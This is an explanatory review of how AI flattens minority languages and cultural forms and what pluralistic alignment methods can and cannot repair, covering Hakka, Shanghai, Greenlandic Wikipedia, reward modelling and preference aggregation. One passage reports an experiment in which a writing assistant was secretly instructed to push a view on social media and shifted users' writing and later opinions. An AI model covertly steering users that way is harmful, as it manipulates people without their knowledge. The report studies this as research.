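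But new forms don't bring back old ones. A language takes far longer to develop than a musical genre, so gaining a new genre doesn't make up for losing a language.

Contrary to Acerbi, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) concludes that the documented harms currently outweigh the evidence that AI fosters diversity. The balance of evidence depends partly on what researchers look for. A study that measures the average similarity of thousands of texts would probably miss a new style with a few hundred users.

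### How far can a taste for rare forms go?

The three-person model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much a desire for distinctiveness could help a community's form survive. Suppose people in the community favour rare forms (D = −0.5), and a fraction *m* of their role models are outsiders who never use the community's form. When the form is rare, the preference multiplies its share by about 1.5 in each generation, and outside influence multiplies it by 1 − *m*. The form therefore survives if fewer than a third of the role models are outsiders. With conformity of the same strength, the limit was about 6%.

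But the form survives only among a minority of the community. With 20% of role models from outside, a form that starts at 90% of the community settles at about 24%, because people who like rare things lose interest in it while it is common. The model also allows only two forms, whereas a real young musician who wants to stand out can invent a style instead of learning an old one.

### Do people avoid wording that sounds like AI?

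Liu Xia reports, without giving figures, that more and more people avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI for fear that readers will think a machine wrote their text.

The decline of "delve" in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues analysed fits this account, but newer GPT models also used the word less, so speakers may have encountered it less often. Other words typical of AI did not decline in the same way, so this is fair evidence that people dropped one notorious word, but only weak evidence that they were rejecting AI's style in general. A better test would track words that the public mocks but models still use heavily.

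People also have trouble resisting an influence they haven't noticed. Liu Xia describes an experiment in which researchers secretly instructed a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant changed what people wrote and still affected their opinions in a survey weeks later.

People also can't easily tell whether an idea is distinctive. The computer scientist Emily Wenger compared 22 models with 102 people on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different ideas. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but more alike as a group. A writer who accepts a suggestion because it seems unusual can't see how many others received it.

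Even when people manage to avoid sounding like ChatGPT, they may not help a minority form. Replacing "delve into" with "look at" makes someone sound less like ChatGPT but not more Singaporean. And if a dialect shares a habit with ChatGPT, its speakers may come under pressure to drop that habit.

### A framework for Hakka

A community that wants to keep its forms can also try to build or adapt a model. In an October 2026 paper on Hakka in Taiwan, Chang sets out what such a model would need and how researchers could tell whether it worked.

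Hakka was losing speakers long before chatbots existed. Chang cites an analysis of national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016, which linked breaks in its transmission between generations to television, migration out of Hakka areas and intermarriage. AI could add to these pressures if chatbots handle some tasks better in Mandarin, because people may switch to Mandarin for those tasks even if they value Hakka as much as before. They would then write less Hakka, leaving less text for training later models. Chang presents this as a proposed mechanism, not a finding.

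The remedy in the paper is "cultural grounding", which has four layers.

| Layer | What it requires | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Material from different dialects, generations and genres, with a record of its origin | More data can repeat the old imbalance between dialects |
| Model | Answers that keep the dialect the user asked for | Fluent text can replace local forms with one standard |
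| Service | Speech interfaces and help with practical tasks | People may not use it |
| Governance | Community power over collection, correction and reuse | Developers may consult people without giving them a veto |

Chang distinguishes these provisions from the result, which the paper calls "re-centering" and which means that people can find information in Hakka, complete tasks in it, see it in public, contribute to it, and produce new material that others use. A chatbot that supports Hakka or generates a lot of it is not enough to count as success. The effort can succeed even if Mandarin keeps its lead, and some standardization may be useful, for instance in teaching.

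The paper makes eight predictions and tests none of them. One is that poor AI performance in a minority language makes willing speakers switch to a dominant one. Another is that if two systems have equally good data and models, the one the community has real authority over will be better at finding and correcting cultural errors. Chang did not measure how well any system handles Hakka, so the paper provides no evidence that AI is harming the language or could help it.

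It does describe usable tests. Researchers could have models rewrite texts from several Hakka dialects, with and without asking for standard language, and ask speakers which features survived. Chang warns against counting a text as perfectly preserved if it never contained a dialect feature. Counting texts this way seems to have lowered the average erasure rate in the study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian emails.

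Researchers could also compare a general model's output with and without relevant documents, retrieved either through ordinary search or from a collection chosen by Hakka speakers. Ordinary search may not be enough, because in a 2025 study by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, which Chang cites, it improved models' scores on cultural facts but did not make their open-ended answers seem to reflect more familiarity with the culture, and it could increase stereotyping.

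### Rebuilding a Shanghai street

Yang and colleagues observed people using a locally tuned model. Nine pairs spent 80 minutes in virtual-reality headsets, building a street in central Shanghai as they imagined it. They described objects aloud, a researcher typed in the descriptions, and AI turned them into pictures and then into three-dimensional models that the pair could move and resize.

The general image model, FLUX.1, often got the city wrong. It could not produce a convincing Shikumen house, a type found in the city's old lanes. When one participant asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles, the model added lanterns, steeply upturned roof brackets and a lot of red. The participant called the result "too Western", presumably because it looked like a foreigner's caricature of China.

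The researchers trained a small add-on to the model with 312 pictures of Haipai buildings, and participants could request it at any time. One pair of participants complained that the general model's output didn't look like Shanghai. After switching to the add-on, they asked only for a red restaurant and got a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style, which they then built on with more detailed requests.

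This result is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. Participants chose when to switch, often because they were already dissatisfied, and they knew which version they were using. The software also added the words "Shanghai building" to activate the local version. Those words alone may have helped, although the general model had failed on other prompts that named Shanghai styles. All 18 participants had spent at least three years in the city, but only two gave it as their hometown, and none was over 40. Older residents might have judged the same restaurant differently.

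Participants supplied much of the local detail themselves. When a pair generated a breakfast shop, one of them remembered the big steamer that used to stand at the entrance to such shops, and they added it. They also pushed the buildings together until the street felt as crowded as the lanes they remembered.

The model's output sometimes changed what participants set out to make. One participant asked for a building with a cat-shaped neon sign and received only the sign. The participant and their partner liked it so much that they dropped the building and made neon the theme of their street. Yang and colleagues warn that such output may begin to shape people's memories instead of representing them. Another pair disagreed over whether old lanes or skyscrapers were the real Shanghai, and settled on a generated tower that mixed the two. Haipai also began as a mixture, but a street assembled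 from such compromises is a new design rather than a record of a street that existed.

### Machine translation in Greenlandic Wikipedia

Easy generation can also fill a small language with bad text. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers and official status, and it had its own Wikipedia for about two decades. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces a statement by a member of the Language Committee, which accepted a proposal to close the site. According to the statement, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in all that time, and the site had hardly grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-made text came at first from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and it was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

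Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 MIT report, likewise finds that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the site with machine translations containing grammatical errors and meaningless words.

Machine translation probably filled a gap in the Greenlandic encyclopedia rather than driving its writers away, since there had never been more than one or two. The number of speakers doesn't explain the gap, because 60,000 people are more than enough to write an encyclopedia. Eurac Research describes Danish as the language of advancement in Greenland, and public authorities often issue legal documents in it. Greenlanders who want to reach readers or improve their prospects may have more reason to write in Danish.

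A meaningless word belongs to neither Danish nor Greenlandic, so it is not a case of flattening. But a learner or a program may not detect the error. Quality filters that use Wikipedia as a reference could therefore accept such words as good Greenlandic, and training on them would add to the risk of model collapse.

### Reviewers, ownership and human material

The general image model made mistakes in Shanghai too, but people who knew the city saw each building as the model generated it and could reject, replace or repurpose it. Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost nobody to do this. Models also generate text faster than people can review it. A volunteer who can check ten articles a week would need almost a year to check 500 machine translations posted in one afternoon. A community with few fluent reviewers would therefore do better to check text before publication than to clean it up afterwards.

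Whether those reviewers have any power depends on who controls the data. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), developers in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, argue that Inuktitut language technology must stay in community ownership to protect against malicious uses of AI. They were continuing community-led work in October 2026 while leaders in the field called for a pause. The Shanghai model did not meet this standard, because the researchers chose its 312 pictures and so decided which buildings counted as Haipai. Yang and colleagues recommend that communities make such choices themselves in future.

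Ownership doesn't settle whose version of a culture a model should learn. Chang notes that official experts or speakers of a prestigious dialect may dominate a community's decisions. The Swiss evaluators described earlier had a similar problem on a small scale, since only the German speakers noticed the Bavarian lederhosen. Chang suggests recording such disagreements instead of forcing a single answer, and letting people correct or withdraw material.

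How much human material a project needs depends on what the model can already do. A few hundred pictures were enough to change the style of building a model drew, presumably because it could already draw walls, roofs and windows. Many hours of recordings did not reliably improve music models' Hindustani or makam pieces. To use a language, a model needs vocabulary, grammar and appropriate ways of addressing people, and 312 sentences would cover very little of that. Chang gives priority to varied recordings, everyday conversation, local knowledge and new creative work, which existing collections often lack. Such recordings could improve a model, and would still be useful to learners if the model failed.

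## What can pluralistic alignment change?

Few communities have the money or data to build their own models, and most people use general models from a handful of companies. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make these models represent many value systems and groups instead of one average. Its methods mostly change how developers tune a model or how the model composes an answer, so they address flattening that arises after pretraining.

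### One reward for two groups of raters

For preference tuning, raters compare answers to the same request. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, to the raters' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which *MiCRo* (2025) also uses as its starting point:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here *r* is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and the larger the gap, the more raters should choose the higher-scoring answer. But real datasets pool choices from anonymous raters with very different tastes and values, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes. A single score can't distinguish two groups that firmly disagree from one group that is undecided.

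Suppose 70 of 100 raters always want a business letter to open with "Hello", and the other 30, all of them Indian, always want "Respected sir". The pooled choices favour "Hello" 70 to 30, so it scores higher than "Respected sir" by log(70/30), or about 0.85. Tuning then multiplies the odds of "Respected sir" by (30/70)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The table shows the share of letters that open with "Respected sir" after tuning.

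| Share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 0.005% |

If the untuned model uses both openings equally often and β is 1, each opening's share of the letters matches its share among the raters. If the untuned model already favours "Hello", tuning compounds that imbalance with the raters' own. The minority opening falls to 10%, below both its original share and its share among the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the general formula, under which a tuned model never produces an answer that the untuned model never produced, however much raters like it.

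A smaller β also exaggerates the raters' majority preference. If the model starts by giving every answer equal probability, the sharpening exponent is 1/β, so any β below 1 has this conformist effect, even if raters have no typicality bias. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the highest-scoring answer gets all the probability.

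The disagreement may also disappear before tuning begins. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, a position paper by Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), argues that dataset builders treat disagreement among raters as noise and filter out the examples where it occurs.

Developers could fit a separate reward for each group, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that people's preferences may not follow stable groups. Small groups also provide little data, and a single reward for a large group hides differences among its members.

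### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three goals that a pluralistic model might have.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. If someone asks how families mark the death of a parent, the answer should include all the customs that people recognise as fitting. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of the recognised customs that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's customs that people recognise. If people recognise five customs and the model describes three of them plus one that they don't recognise, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. Validity is needed because coverage alone doesn't penalise a model for inventing customs.

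Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request. For a request to write an email in Singaporean English, the target is what Singaporeans would write, and Singaporean readers could judge how close the model comes. For survey questions, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's distance from the group's answers before and after steering:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

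A positive number means that steering brought the model closer to the group. Steering that produces a caricature may change the output a great deal and still score below zero.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. In the invented wedding example, a developer might want pictures in the same proportions as weddings worldwide. One way to measure the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The model's pictures were 80% white-gown weddings, 8% Hindu ceremonies and 12% other weddings, while the worldwide shares were 25%, 20% and 55%, so the distance is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

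A model's answers can be distributed much like people's and still leave out a minority form. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking rare answers separately.

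The three goals would affect a minority form differently. Matching a whole country's distribution amounts to unbiased copying from a single pool, so it keeps a model from exaggerating the majority but doesn't prevent the loss that comes from pooling. A steerable model could give a community's members the form as often as they use it, if they ask for it or the system can identify them. An Overton-pluralistic answer could mention the form however rare it is.

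Sorensen and colleagues also tested how tuning affects distributional pluralism. They compared older models, including LLaMA 2 and Gemma, with opinion surveys from Japan, the United States and Germany. In all 18 comparisons, the tuned version matched the population's answers less closely than the pretrained one did. Gemma's distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. Tuning moved the model away from American opinion almost as much as from Japanese opinion, so the change looks more like a loss of variety than a shift toward American views.

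Researchers have studied Overton pluralism far less than steerable or distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a goal and a real population to test it on. Some had more than one goal or kind of population, so there were 38 combinations of the two. Only four involved Overton pluralism, compared with 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. None of the four tested whether an answer covered the views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable.

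### Giving raters answers that differ

Preference tuning can learn only from the answers raters see. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want comfort that draws on their faith, but if all four answers they can choose from are secular, their choice can't show that. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens and built a dataset, Community Alignment, to address it.

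They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel or writing advice, and chose one of four answers to each in a local language. Most requests concerned the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For these, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. In every country, the average preference was close to balanced, but substantial numbers of people leaned toward each combination of values.

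The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and a GPT-4o judge placed the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values. At a temperature of 1, a set of four answers from one model contained at least one answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

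Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They ask one model to write all four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". This resembles verbalized sampling but does not ask the model for probabilities. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

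The next experiment tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. The researchers took requests from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values, and made three versions of the data:

- answers drawn independently from one Llama model
- the original answers, drawn independently from 21 models
- answers that one Llama model wrote as a varied set

For each version, the GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always preferred one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. The researchers then tuned two Llama models on these choices and measured how often each tuned model's answers beat the original model's by the same standard. With independently drawn answers, the tuned models won little more than half the time, even when the answers came from 21 models. With varied sets of answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

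This experiment gives strong evidence that the lack of variety in the answers had blocked learning, but weaker evidence about real raters, because the same AI judge made the choices and scored the results. Each tuned model also learned to favour one end of one scale, so the experiment doesn't test whether a single model can serve people who disagree.

The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion on a request divides instead of relying on one rater.

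The experiments covered values, but dialect and style could have the same problem. Raters can't choose a letter that opens with "Respected sir" if none of the four drafts does. Asking for diverse values might not produce that opening, since four letters can express different values in the same standard English.

### Training on many valid answers

Ordinary instruction tuning usually shows a model one good answer to each request. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead show it many answers that could all be right. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, poems in a given format and random draws from a set of numbers.

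A training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. The model predicts each output in turn. For the first, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit it. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, which trains it to adapt. If the first few answers come from a religious person, for instance, the model should give similar answers higher probability. About a fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model must sometimes rely on the outputs alone.

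They applied the method to pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on tasks from sources excluded from the training data. The table gives averages over the three models. The first two rows show the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as naming a member of a category. The last row shows the distance from known distributions, mostly of human answers, where lower is better.

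| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The pretrained models produced varied outputs but needed examples to stay on task, while the instruction-tuned models stayed on task but produced repetitive outputs. Spectrum Tuning largely combined the strengths of both.

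The gains in steerability were smaller. Ordinary instruction tuning had made the models worse at adapting to examples, significantly lowering accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raising it in only seven. Spectrum Tuning mostly avoided this loss but did not improve on the pretrained models. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, for example, the spectrum-tuned Gemma was right 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the pretrained version and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned one.

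Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving one best answer may fundamentally conflict with covering many answers, so developers may need separate models, or a way to combine them.

The tests covered opinions, personal preferences and open-ended text, but not dialect or artistic tradition. The count of valid answers also treats any two different strings as distinct, so 40 festivals from one religion would count as 40 different answers. The approach could suit cultural forms, since a developer could describe a task as "emails from an office in Lagos" and follow the description with real examples, but this would require enough emails written by people in Lagos.

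### Consulting community models

An earlier method leaves the large model unchanged and gives it advisers. For *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model on news and social media posts from the American left, centre and right. Each of these community models comments on a user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For an Overton-pluralistic answer, it summarizes all the comments.
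- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and builds its answer on that.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each option once for every comment, and the system takes a weighted average. The weights can be each community's share of the population.

With the method, answers covered an average of 68.5% more relevant values and came an average of 14.9% closer to national opinion surveys. The match with surveys improved most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%), presumably because the advisers were trained mainly on American sources. Adding an adviser trained on descriptions of African or Asian cultural norms brought answers a further 5% to 7% closer to opinion in countries on the corresponding continent, without worsening the results for others.

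A developer can therefore add a model for a missing community without retraining the large model. However, the large model may not use what the community models produce. Only about half of their comments appeared in the final answers, and about a third of the sentences in those answers came from none of them. A single community model for Asia also has to represent both India and Japan. Wu and Bodhwani add that no way of weighting the community models can restore a perspective that none of them provides.

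*Modular Pluralism* tested values and opinions, using models that are now old, such as LLaMA 2. Its cultural advisers learned about norms, but it did not test whether the advisers' dialect or style reached the final text.

Later methods have tried to do without some of these parts. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, so it needs neither advisers nor a model to summarize them. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates how opinion divides in a population without training on survey results. It also argues that *Modular Pluralism* ignores disagreement within each community.

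*PLURAL* (2026) uses preference data to tune a separate version of a model for each country. The versions moved closer to their target countries in automatic and human evaluations, but they remained much more alike than the countries' value profiles are. A model can thus become more accurate about every country and still flatten the differences between them. Some of the target profiles come from surveys of middle managers, who may not share the values of the wider population.

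### Matching a population's answers

A more direct method is to train a model on the percentages themselves. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. If 54% of people had chosen an option, training rewarded the model for giving that option a probability of 54%.

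The distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions that were not used in training. (This is the Wasserstein distance, in which confusing "top priority" with "lower priority" counts as a larger error than confusing neighbouring options.) Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature can't change the order of a model's answers, so it can't help when the model's most likely answer differs from people's most common one.

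Training on one topic also helped with others. Jo tuned the model separately on each of eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested it on the rest. The model improved in nearly every combination. Some of the largest gains were between closely related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

Another experiment used open-ended questions from the television game *Family Feud*, for which 100 people give short answers to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." These answers are closer to everyday culture than political opinions. The method worked less well here. The total variation distance on new questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, and on about 20% of those questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people gave, even after the method was applied.

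The second model also became worse at creative writing. It stopped about a third of its stories too early and told stories about a girl in a village more often than before. Its jokes became more varied but usually lacked punchlines. Training on very short answers probably explains the abrupt endings. But the repeated stories suggest that matching people's answers to quiz questions doesn't make a model's fiction more varied, and may make it less varied.

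Jo's study used only one very small model, and larger models may keep more of their abilities. The study measured American opinions and common associations rather than minority cultural forms.

### Tone and norms in Reddit communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) comes closest to testing style. It uses data from 6,919 Reddit communities and gives 17 models a profile of each community's values and ways of talking. The models had to predict which of about four comments a community preferred and how votes would be divided, identify a community from its preferences, and write a reply in its style.

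DeepSeek-V3 was the best at choosing the comment a community preferred, but it was right only 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. GPT-4o identified the community in 84% of cases but chose its preferred comment in only 39%. Models also recognized African American English much more reliably than they used it, so recognizing a group seems easier than answering as its members would.

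Models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers. This fits the concern that models serve minority groups worst, although a small Reddit community may be devoted to a rare hobby rather than a minority culture. Models did better when given a community's raw conversations than when given a summary of them, perhaps because a summary leaves out much of how people talk.

The writing task covered tone and linguistic norms along with preferences. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, although it was among the weakest at choosing preferred comments. Three other AI models judged the replies only by comparing the models with one another, so the ranking doesn't show whether even the best replies would sound right to a member. An AI judge could also easily mistake a caricature for a good imitation.

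### Use in public chatbots

Tests on dialect have mostly used remedies other than pluralistic alignment, such as activation steering and prompts that tell the model to preserve dialect. Developers could combine these with pluralistic methods. For example, they could ask a model for several drafts that preserve regional expressions to different degrees and let people from the region choose among them.

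The papers on these methods describe experiments with research models rather than changes to public chatbots. Most of the researchers behind Community Alignment work at Meta, which released the dataset for others to use, but their paper reports tuning only experimental versions of two Llama models. It is unclear whether Meta or another large developer has used such methods in a deployed model. Lin and Wei describe most deployed systems as "one-size-fits-all", meaning that developers tune them toward universal standards such as helpfulness and safety.

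Companies also have a reason for caution, because a service that adopts any perspective on request would also adopt hateful ones. Its developers would therefore have to decide which perspectives to allow. Pretrained models are often better than instruction-tuned ones at adapting to individuals and matching populations, but many companies don't give the public access to them. Sorensen and colleagues ask whether a company can offer an equally adaptable model and still maintain its safety limits.

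## What can pluralistic alignment not repair?

Even a pluralistic method that works as intended may not keep a minority form in use. Some obstacles are mathematical, while others concern who decides what a group's form is and whether the group wants a model to produce it at all.

### Matching the pool's proportions

Suppose a distributional method succeeds completely, and a model produces each verse form as often as it occurs in a chosen pool. Even with this unbiased copying, a form with a 2% share of the pool appears in only 2% of the model's default outputs. Someone who asks for ten poems has an 18% chance of seeing the form at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and would need to ask for 35 for the chance to exceed 50%.

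Pooling and chance loss also remain, and no reweighting can bring back a form that the model never produces.

Defenders of pluralistic alignment can answer that developers don't have to match that pool. Wu and Bodhwani consider it defensible for a system either to estimate how common a view is or to deliberately give neglected views more room, if the developer says which one it does. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, suggest corrective weights, or letting users choose which population a model reflects.

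A correction can make a rare form much more common. With an anticonformist sharpening exponent of 0.5, a form with a 2% share and a single rival rises to 12.5%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten requests rises to 74%. But the same setting also makes rare mistakes more common, so someone who knows the tradition has to tell them apart from rare forms.

### Steering depends on the user and the model

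A user who asks for a form by name avoids the 2% problem, but people who don't name one still get the default, including children who can't ask for a form because they have never heard of it. If a fifth of a community's members ask for their own form and the model gets it right half the time, only one member in ten receives it.

A model may also change its output on request without getting closer to the real form. Wu and Bodhwani warn that naming a group can trigger exaggerated associations, and recommend including questions on which the groups hardly differ. A model that invents a difference on those questions is stereotyping. The same check would work for dialect, and ChatGPT-4's version of an academic abstract in Nigerian English would have failed it.

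A system could spare users the effort by guessing what they want from their location. *PLURAL* notes that a model risks stereotyping if it defaults to the average of a user's country, and flattening if it ignores the country. Ratto and colleagues say a system should not infer protected identities unless they are relevant and the user has stated them. The user's writing is a better guide, since a model can match the dialect of a message without guessing who wrote it. The model then doesn't need to ask, but it must still be able to write the dialect without caricature.

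### What opinion data leave out

The resources Wu and Bodhwani list for testing pluralistic models are viewpoints, survey answers, ratings of chatbot replies, and profiles of people's values. A model could match Jordanian opinion on divorce exactly and still be unable to address a professor the way a student in Amman would. Survey answers also don't record a storyteller's intonation or the pitch of the second note of bayati.

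Ratings of whole answers contain more of this information, but a reward model may be unable to use it. The model converts each answer into a list of numbers and scores the list. If two letters differ only in their greeting and receive the same numbers, they also receive the same score, even if raters preferred one of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that more detailed lists reduce this loss of information but can expose more disagreements that no single score can fit. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

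The methods aren't restricted to opinions, though. A singer can compare two recordings as easily as a voter can compare two statements. But the methods can't replace the examples. If both recordings have the second note of bayati at the wrong pitch, the model can't learn the right pitch from the singer's choice between them.

### Which people should a model match?

A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still chooses A half the time overall, as the population does.

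Testing smaller groups would reveal this error, but surveys soon have too few people in each group. A national sample of 500 would include about ten people from a minority that makes up 2% of the country, too few to show how its old and young members differ.

The result also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a system gives equal weight to four dialects of a language, so each gets 25% of the output. If a linguist then reclassifies one dialect as two, the two together get 40%, although nobody has changed how they speak.

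Ratto and colleagues ask whether a model should match its users worldwide, a local community, experts or historically marginalized groups. They add that inequality shapes what people say they prefer. If schools have taught for generations that a dialect is bad English, many of its speakers may say in a survey that they want formal letters written in the standard dialect. The developer must then either repeat the schools' judgement by following the survey or override the speakers by ignoring it. Reporting results for each group and letting users choose which population the model matches would make these decisions visible, but the developer would still have to decide which populations to offer.

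### One reward for people who disagree

Several formal results show what happens when developers fit one reward to raters with conflicting preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the reward must differ from what a distinctive group wants by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D is the upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent each answer. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so if one supplies 10% of the ratings and the other 90%, the smaller group's minimum error is nine times the larger group's. A second theorem extends the result from the reward to the tuned model.

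They also tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small model. Most raters wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. The model tuned on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

The theorem rules out only a single reward that suits everybody. The paper's remedy is to fit several rewards, one for each group that an algorithm detects in the ratings, and then tune the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The table shows how often each group gets its preferred opening under this and other rules in the earlier example, where 70 raters want a letter to open with "Hello" and 30 want "Respected sir". The figures are for tuning with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

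| Rule | The 70 | The 30 | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize a single reward | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Match the raters' proportions | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Do the best for the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give each rater the opening they want | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last rule is the best, but it requires knowing what each person wants. Among the other rules, helping the minority lowers the average. The third rule also depends on the algorithm finding the right groups, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster of similar ratings may not correspond to a real community.

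### How strongly people care

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but gives little information about how much the difference matters to them. Suppose that "Respected sir" lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points for each of the 70 raters and "Hello" lowers it by 0.9 points for each of the 30 raters. "Respected sir" then causes a smaller total loss, 21 points compared with 27. But if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in satisfaction multiplied by 5, "Hello" wins about 58% of the comparisons.

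Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method delivers. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

where *s* is the multiplier, 5 in the example. This gives about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. For large *s*, the worst case for ordinary preference tuning is at least about twice as bad, and it can be exponentially worse when tuning must keep the model close to its earlier version. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

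### Preferences that go in circles

With three or more answers, majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. If three equal groups rank condolence letters A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a gap of log 2 between two scores. The three gaps around the loop would have to add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps around any loop of three scores add up to zero. The best single reward therefore scores all three letters equally, so tuning leaves their proportions unchanged, and a model that mostly wrote letter A before tuning still does afterward.

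*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent majority preferences only if they contain no loops, such as majorities preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the paper's model of how people rank answers, the probability of at least one loop quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Real rankings may be more orderly than the model assumes, and one loop among hundreds of answers may do little harm.

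Liu and colleagues favour an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward. Two models compete, each trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. In the three-letter example, both models end up writing each letter equally often. Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee higher average satisfaction in the worst case.

However, the method gives varied answers only when no single answer beats all the others. If 70% of people prefer "Hello" to the only other opening, it would choose "Hello" every time. Liu and colleagues prove that an outright winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, but the resulting mixture may not include the answer a particular minority wants.

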